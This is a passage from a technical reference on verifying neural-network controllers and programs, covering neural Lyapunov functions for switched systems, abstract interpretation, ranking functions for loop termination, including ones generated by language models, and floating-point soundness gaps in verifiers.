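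Suppose the state is on the x₁ axis and the system uses mode 2 for a quarter turn. The state moves from the short axis of an ellipse to its long axis, which multiplies its distance from the origin by √2. Damping over the 1.11 seconds of the quarter turn multiplies the distance by 0.80, so the net factor is 1.13. If the system then switches to mode 1, the next quarter turn again leads from a short axis to a long one. Switching each time the state reaches an axis increases the distance by 65% per full turn.

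### One function for all modes, or one for each

A common Lyapunov function is a single V that decreases in every mode, so it proves stability however the system switches. The pair above therefore cannot have one.

A discrete-time switched system with linear modes has a common Lyapunov function whenever it is stable under all switching sequences. *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Debauche, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the joint spectral radius, the growth factor per step under the worst possible sequence. The system is stable exactly when this number is below 1. In that case there is a norm, a measure of the state's distance from the origin, that shrinks at every step in every mode and so serves as the common Lyapunov function.

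Finding the norm can be hard. No algorithm can determine in every case whether the joint spectral radius is above or below 1. Searching only norms with elliptical level sets can overestimate the radius by a factor of up to √n for n state variables, so a stable system may fail the test. ReLU networks without constant terms can represent norms with polygonal level sets, which can approximate any norm. Debauche and colleagues derive network sizes that guarantee a given precision, but these sizes are extremely large. Their paper also tests smaller networks experimentally.

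Multiple Lyapunov functions can handle systems that are stable only under restricted switching. Each mode i has its own function Vᵢ, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Huang and colleagues require two further conditions:

- Vᵢ decreases under the law of mode i throughout the region.
- Wherever the system may switch from mode i to mode j, Vⱼ(x) < Vᵢ(x).

The value of the active mode's function then falls both between switches and at each switch. The proof holds for any number of switches, so it avoids tracking the growing number of mode sequences, which computing reachable sets requires.

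### Neural multiple Lyapunov functions

Huang and colleagues train one network per mode. They subtract each network's value at the origin so that Vᵢ is exactly zero there. They penalise sampled states where Vᵢ is not positive, where Vᵢ does not decrease, or where the system may switch from i to j but Vⱼ is not below Vᵢ. Training is counterexample-guided, and dReal searches for violations after each round.

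An earlier paper, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), uses a similar loop, proposing quadratic or piecewise quadratic Lyapunov functions by convex optimisation and checking them with a mixed-integer solver. The loop finishes after finitely many rounds if the set of valid functions is not too thin. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) covers other hybrid systems that have a mixed-integer formulation.

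Huang and colleagues ran four experiments, all on systems with two state variables. Each proof covers a disc around the equilibrium, except for a small ball at its centre. Training found functions that satisfied the conditions in every case. The paper does not report network sizes or running times.

| System | Modes | Radius of the disc | Radius left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with damping 0.1 or 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 0.15 |
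| Linear pair A₁ and A₂ | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Linear maps in discrete time | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Nonlinear equations in continuous time | 3 | 3 | 0.15 |

The pendulum may switch to the higher damping at angles between −2.2 and −1.8 radians, and back between 1.8 and 2.2. Friction removes energy in both modes, and a slightly modified energy function is a common Lyapunov function on this disc. The discrete-time example also has a common Lyapunov function, the ordinary distance from the origin. Each of its three maps shrinks this distance by at least 17% per step, so the system is stable under any switching.

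Only the linear pair is known to need a separate function for each mode. The system can switch from mode 1 to mode 2 in a small square around (0, −2), and back in a small square around (2, 0). The hand-made functions V₁ and V₂ from above already satisfy all the conditions, because V₂ < V₁ wherever |x₁| < |x₂|, and the reverse holds wherever |x₁| > |x₂|. After a switch to mode 2, V₂ is at most 4.92 and falling, but it is at least 6.48 throughout the square where the system could switch back. The same bounds hold in the other direction, so each run can switch at most once, and the example also does not test repeated switching.

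The nonlinear example reveals a gap in the theorem. In its first mode, the state variables s and v change at the rates −s + 2s²v and −v. From the point (2, 2), which lies inside the disc of radius 3, the product sv starts at 4 and changes at the rate 2sv(sv − 1), so it becomes infinite after about 0.14 units of time. Since v only decreases, s must become infinite. Switching cannot prevent this, because the system may leave the first mode only where s is between −0.5 and 0.5.

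The theorem nevertheless concludes that every run starting in the disc converges. dReal's result on the inequalities may have been correct, since a function can keep decreasing along a run that leaves the disc. The theorem lacks the condition that runs stay in the region where the inequalities hold. Yang and colleagues include this condition in their formula.

### What the conditions exclude

In the framework of Huang and colleagues, a system that reaches a switching region may switch but doesn't have to. It could stay in one mode forever, so every mode has to be stable on its own, which excludes systems that need switching to be stable. For example, if the entries −0.2 in A₁ and A₂ were 0.1, both modes would spiral outwards. A controller could still stabilise the system by always choosing the mode that leads from a long axis to a short one, which would reduce the distance by 21% per quarter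 turn. A proof would have to use the compulsory switches and require each Vᵢ to decrease only where its mode can be active.

All modes also have to share one equilibrium, which rules out an ordinary thermostat. Its heating mode drives the room towards a temperature above the target, and its off mode lets the room cool to the outside temperature. The temperature keeps moving within a band, so a barrier function suits this system better. The switching condition also leaves out resets, though it could include a reset r by requiring Vⱼ(r(x)) < Vᵢ(x).

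Huang and colleagues describe arbitrary switching as a special case in which every switching region covers the whole disc. Their strict inequality cannot hold in this case, because it would require both V₁ < V₂ and V₂ < V₁ at the same state. Training therefore has no solution to find, though they attribute the failure they observe to conflicting gradients. Replacing < with ≤ would allow all modes to share a common Lyapunov function.

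### Replacing dReal with bound propagation

No published work appears to have verified multiple Lyapunov functions with linear bound propagation. That it should be possible is an inference from the form of the conditions, which split into separate inequalities:

- For each mode i, Vᵢ is positive and its rate of change under mode i is negative, over a box around the disc. "Or" clauses exempt the ball at the centre and the corners outside the disc.
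- For each permitted switch from i to j, Vᵢ − Vⱼ is positive over the switching region.

Each inequality contains the law of at most one mode, so the graph has no jump, and the verifier doesn't have to bound a step function or split on a guard. The switching regions in all four experiments are already boxes. For the linear pair with the hand-made functions, V₁ − V₂ = x₂² − x₁² is at least 3.2 throughout the region around (0, −2), which is a large enough margin to prove without much splitting. The number of inequalities grows with the number of modes and permitted switches, but not with the length of a run.

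α,β-CROWN already supports the other parts, including gradients of tanh networks and combinations of "and" and "or". The tutorial also describes an interface that accepts constraints written for dReal after a change to one import line. dReal can manage two state variables, so the benefit would come with larger networks and more variables, where the work on single-mode certificates found the largest speed differences.

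The new proof should also include the condition missing from the theorem. One way is to choose a level c and prove that every Vᵢ exceeds c on the edge of the region. If the region is a box in n variables, this adds 2n inequalities per mode, one for each face. The certificate would then cover only runs that start in a mode i with Vᵢ at most c. In the nonlinear example, this would exclude the point (2, 2) in the first mode.

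## Programs: branches, loops and lookup tables

Ordinary software is a switched system too. An "if" statement chooses between two calculations as a guard chooses between two modes, and a loop repeats a calculation as a controller repeats its time step. Programs also have features that equations of motion lack, such as lookup tables, pointers and loops whose number of iterations depends on the data.

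### Which constructs fit a computation graph

A ReLU network is a simple program. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, writes one out as a list of weighted sums, with an "if" for each ReLU. Only some program constructs can be translated the other way, into a graph.

| Program construct | How to verify it |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in a fixed order | Put each operation in the graph |
| "If" and "else" | Use a step function and split at the condition |
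| Loop with a fixed number of rounds | Copy the body once per round |
| Lookup in a fixed table | Treat each entry the index can reach as a case |
| Loop whose length depends on the data | Find a loop invariant, and a ranking function to prove that the loop ends |
| Pointers, arrays that change, integers that overflow | Use a program verifier |

A graph fixes in advance which value feeds which operation. A pointer, which holds the memory address of another value, breaks this rule, because writing through it may change any value whose address it could hold. Integer overflow also causes trouble. In Java, adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648.

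Even constructs that a verifier could handle in principle have to be implemented in the tool. LeCates and Wu list sums, differences, ReLUs and sigmoids among the operations for their bound propagator, Luna, but not comparisons or products of two variables. To add an operation, a developer has to write its linear bounds, code that bounds it with intervals, and code that reads it from the network file.

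### A loop with one branch

Suppose x starts between 0 and 1, and each round of a loop applies the rule

next(x) = x − 0.4 if x ≥ 0.5, and x + 0.3 otherwise.

Interval arithmetic without splitting uses only the fact that each round changes x by between −0.4 and 0.3. After three rounds, the computed range for x has grown to between −1.2 and 1.9. This range allows for impossible runs, such as one that starts at 0 and subtracts 0.4 three times.

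Splitting at 0.5 removes these runs. Values from 0.5 to 1 move to [0.1, 0.6], and values below 0.5 move to [0.3, 0.8), so after one round x lies in [0.1, 0.8). In the next round, the part from 0.5 upwards moves to [0.1, 0.4) and the part below 0.5 moves to [0.4, 0.8). Together these make up [0.1, 0.8) again, so x stays in that interval in every later round.

A loop invariant is a condition that holds at the start of every round. To prove one, a verifier checks that it holds when the loop begins and that any single round preserves it. The interval [0.1, 0.8) is an invariant from the second round on, and the interval from 0 to 1 is an invariant from the start. For either interval, the verifier examines only one copy of the loop body, however many times the loop runs.

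In this example, linear bounds can give the same result without a split. The rule equals x + 0.3 − 0.7H(x − 0.5), where H is the step function. If both linear bounds on H have slope 1/0.7, x cancels and the next value lies between 0.1 and 0.8. This works because the possible values after each round fill one interval, unlike those of the vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side.

### Abstract interpretation

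In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of states instead of single states. The simplest description is an interval for each variable, and a more precise one is a system of linear inequalities. For every kind of statement, the analyser needs a rule that returns a description covering all possible results. LeCates and Wu classify CROWN as abstract interpretation, with linear bounds as the descriptions.

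After a branch, the analyser joins the two results into one description that covers both. This keeps the number of cases from doubling at every "if". Joining the two intervals from the first round above loses nothing, because they overlap. But if a network can choose only move 1 or move 7, joining them into an interval adds the five moves in between.

For a loop, the analyser joins the states before the loop with those after each round until its description of the states stops growing. This final description is an invariant of the loop. In the example, the analyser starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and stops after one round, because the new values already lie inside that interval. A counter that rises from 0 to 100 would take 100 rounds. To shorten this, the analyser can use widening, which means replacing a limit with infinity if it keeps growing. It then applies the loop's condition,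 that the counter is below 100, to restore the correct range. Widening ensures that the analysis ends, but the invariant it finds may be too loose to prove the property.

In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) make such analysers faster for networks by avoiding repeated work when a tool analyses the same architecture with different inputs and properties. Their tool handled networks with up to 153 times as many neurons as the largest network the compared systems completed.

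### Programs that call networks

*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) connects a program analyser to a network verifier. When the analyser reaches a call to the network, it passes the range of possible inputs to the verifier and receives a range of possible outputs. Without this exchange, the analyser would have to assume that the network may return anything, and the verifier would have to assume that the program may send any input.

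The method was tested on Racetrack, in which a vehicle has to cross a grid map without hitting an obstacle. The controller consists of about 400 lines of C and a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer. It runs for at most 50 steps. At many of them, random interference may make the program ignore the network and set the acceleration to zero, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The program analyser alone could prove neither that the vehicle avoids crashes nor that it reaches the goal. With the network analysis, it proved both for the vast majority of starting cells, as long as the interference stopped within three cells of an obstacle. Each starting cell took 12 to 19 minutes on average, and the network analysis accounted for only 16% to 30% of that time.

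The proofs depended on two refinements of the program analysis. First, the analysis can represent a value with several separate intervals, so moves 1 and 7 are not merged into the range 1 to 7. Second, it handles lookup tables exactly if the program fills them once and never changes them. Suppose a table contains 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the index lies between 0 and 6. An analyser that summarises the whole table with one interval gets 0 to 13. The analysis by Christakis and colleagues looks up the seven reachable entries and gets 0 to 8.

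The same approach could handle the learned index from the beginning of this reference, in which one network's prediction selects a second network. For a narrow range of keys, the first network can select only a few second networks, and the verifier could bound each one separately, but a wide range would produce many cases.

### Controllers written as decision trees

A decision tree is a program made of nested "if" statements. Each statement compares one variable with a fixed number, and each leaf returns one action. The loop above is a tree with two leaves.

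*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) extracts decision trees from trained neural-network controllers because trees are easier to verify. An extracted tree may act differently from the network it imitates, so the proof applies only if engineers install the tree itself. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this problem by rewriting a network as a tree that returns the same actions.

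*VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) trains trees directly and verifies them together with the plant. The states that lead to a given leaf form a box, so a box of states can be split along the leaves into smaller boxes, each with a single known action. The controller therefore adds no relaxation error, and all the looseness comes from the plant. However, splitting can produce many boxes, since a box that touches ten leaves becomes ten boxes. To limit their number, VESPA drops any box that lies inside another box with the same action, which does not affect the result.

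If the proof fails, VESPA traces the violation back to earlier states and trains the tree further from there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Some controllers scored nearly perfectly in ordinary tests, but VESPA could not prove any of them safe for all 200 steps, and it could verify one for only 27. Some may be safe for longer than VESPA could prove, because the bounds on the plant are loose. On a version of MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a controller that provably reaches the goal from every permitted start. This required dividing the starting positions into 16,384 intervals.

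### Proving that a loop ends

A ranking function proves that a loop finishes, which an invariant can't do even if it shows that nothing goes wrong during the loop. It is a function of the program's variables that never falls below zero and decreases by at least a fixed amount in every round. If it starts at 12 and decreases by at least 1 each time, the loop ends within 12 rounds. Ranking functions are roughly the program counterpart of Lyapunov functions for physical systems.

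Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, use small ReLU networks as ranking functions. One example is a loop that adds 1 to x as long as x < y or x < z. No linear function of the three variables works, because any that always decreases can also fall below every limit. The network

f = ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(z − x)

is never negative and decreases by at least 1 per round. Giacobbe and colleagues record runs of the program, train a network to decrease along them, and then use an SMT solver to check the decrease for every possible state.

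To make this final check, a bound-propagation tool would need limits on x, y and z for its relaxations, and it would have to account for the variables being whole numbers. If x could be 2.999 while y is 3 and z is 0, one round would lower f by only 0.001. For whole numbers, x < y means x ≤ y − 1, which guarantees a decrease of at least 1.

The table compares the number of programs for which each tool proved termination. The figures for neural ranking functions are averages over five runs.

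| Tool | Existing benchmarks (110 programs) | Benchmarks written for the paper (14 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ranking functions, 7 neurons | 84.2 | 13 |
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 95 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

The neural method did worse than the two best conventional tools on the existing benchmarks. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote the other 14 programs to include conditions joined by "or" and nonlinear expressions, which the existing sets mostly lack. The method can also fail because recorded runs do not show why two variables agree. If i and j are equal at the start of every round, training may produce a function of j, and the solver then needs the invariant i = j to confirm it.

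Language models can now find many of these proofs. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RAINFALL, in which a model adds a ranking function to a C program as extra code and assertions. Conventional tools then check that the model has not altered the original program, that the assertions are enough to prove termination, and that they always hold. If a check fails, RAINFALL returns the reason to the model and asks for a correction.

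One example is a loop that runs while x > 0, subtracting y from x and adding 1 to y in each round. If y starts below zero, x grows at first, and no single linear ranking function exists. A two-phase proof succeeds because y rises until it is positive, and x falls from then on.

With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs. The winner of the termination category in the 2026 software verification competition proved 311, and the two methods combined proved 346. An earlier tool, LOOPY, also uses language models to generate loop invariants and checks them in the same way.

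Conventional tools usually search for a loop's invariant or ranking function within a fixed family of formulas, and fail if the family contains no suitable one. A language model can propose any formula that a programmer could write. A wrong proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, as long as the checker is correct. Language models therefore make loops that are too long to unroll easier to verify, because finding a suitable formula is usually harder than checking it.

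### From the world to the network's inputs

Engineers state requirements in speeds, distances and switches, but a network verifier accepts only limits on the numbers a network receives and returns. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Suppose a program divides a car's speed by 50 before passing it to the network. The requirement to brake above 30 metres per second then becomes a property of inputs above 0.6. If someone later changes the divisor to 60, a proof of that property still holds for the network but covers only speeds above 36 metres per second.

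Categorical inputs cause a related problem. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the usual query also allows every number in between, although 0.5 means nothing. Treating the two values as separate cases is exact, but the number of cases doubles with each such input.

The standard query format, VNN-LIB, does little to simplify the translation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it had no formally defined meaning when they wrote. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image. Engineers can instead write the property at a higher level in the specification languages CAISAR and Vehicle, which generate the queries automatically. A Vehicle specification can also include the conversion between physical quantities and network inputs.

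Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use Vehicle to divide a proof between two kinds of tool. Their example is a car in a crosswind. In each step, the wind speed w changes by at most 1, the position p changes by the velocity v plus the new wind speed, and a sensor measures the new position to within 0.25. The network N receives the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change in velocity. The network verifier has to prove only that

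|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

The rest of the proof is algebra. After each step, p + v + w equals N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s, minus twice the new sensor error, plus the previous sensor error. Its absolute value is therefore below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2. The next position is this sum plus the next change in the wind, so it is less than 3 units from the centre. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, and the same argument applies to the following step. The car therefore never leaves a road that extends 3 units to either side, and the verifier has to examine only one box with two inputs.

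Daggitt and colleagues carried out the program's half of the proof in four interactive theorem provers, which check every step of a mathematical argument. They also proved that a medical device with a network controller stays safe in continuous time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had already combined network verifiers with a logic for hybrid systems to cover unlimited time, but they joined the two halves by hand. This approach requires someone to find a property that is true of the network and strong enough for the algebra.

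### When rounding breaks a proof

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, 0.5 − 0.4 gives about 0.09999999999999998, which is below 0.1. A program that runs the rule therefore violates the invariant [0.1, 0.8), even though the invariant holds for the mathematical rule. A slightly wider interval, from 0.09 to 0.81, holds for both, because one application of the rule maps it to almost exactly 0.1 to 0.8, which leaves room for rounding error.

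Rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the network's. A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Its bounds then hold for the network in exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the network as a computer runs it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Evaluated from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They used such differences to build networks whose behaviour changes with the hardware or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed the change.

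*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that even a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic can approve unsafe results. The certifier compares the winning class's lead with a limit on how much that lead can change. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a large number to the small signal rounds away some of the signal's digits.

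The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. The same search found none for the unaltered network or for two others trained normally. At the usual disturbance sizes, the danger therefore seems to come mainly from manipulated networks. Murray's own certifier also bounds the difference between the rounded and exact outputs, and requires the lead to be large enough to cover that difference.

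Program verifiers can analyse floating-point rounding directly if they receive the network as C code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 tasks. On average, they answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. They could not reliably check more than one network layer at a time.

### Proofs that another program can check

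A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A "verified" result is harder to confirm, because the verifier is a large program that may contain errors. Some verifiers, such as Marabou, therefore also produce a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this proof as a tree that repeats the verifier's case distinctions. Each final case has a list of multipliers that shows why it contains no counterexample.

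For example, the property for the two-neuron network from the first section was that y stays below 2.5. Where both neurons are on, y = 2x₁, so a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1. Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2 and combining them gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The checker confirms that the multipliers are not negative, that x₁ cancels, and that the remaining numerical statement is false. It also has to confirm that the cases together cover every input. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

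This check is simple enough to carry out with exact fractions. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, but researchers have written another in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification. The Imandra checker is slower because its arithmetic is exact, and it guards only against errors in the verifier. A property proved for the network in exact arithmetic can still fail when the network runs with rounded numbers.

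Closing that gap requires a proof about floating-point arithmetic, such as the theory behind Murray's certifier. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop this theory and its formal proof in the theorem prover Rocq. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language models' reasoning. But it cannot check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant, so Murray reviewed the definitions, assumptions and main statements himself. The Rocq proof does not cover the certifier used in the experiments, which is a separate Python program.
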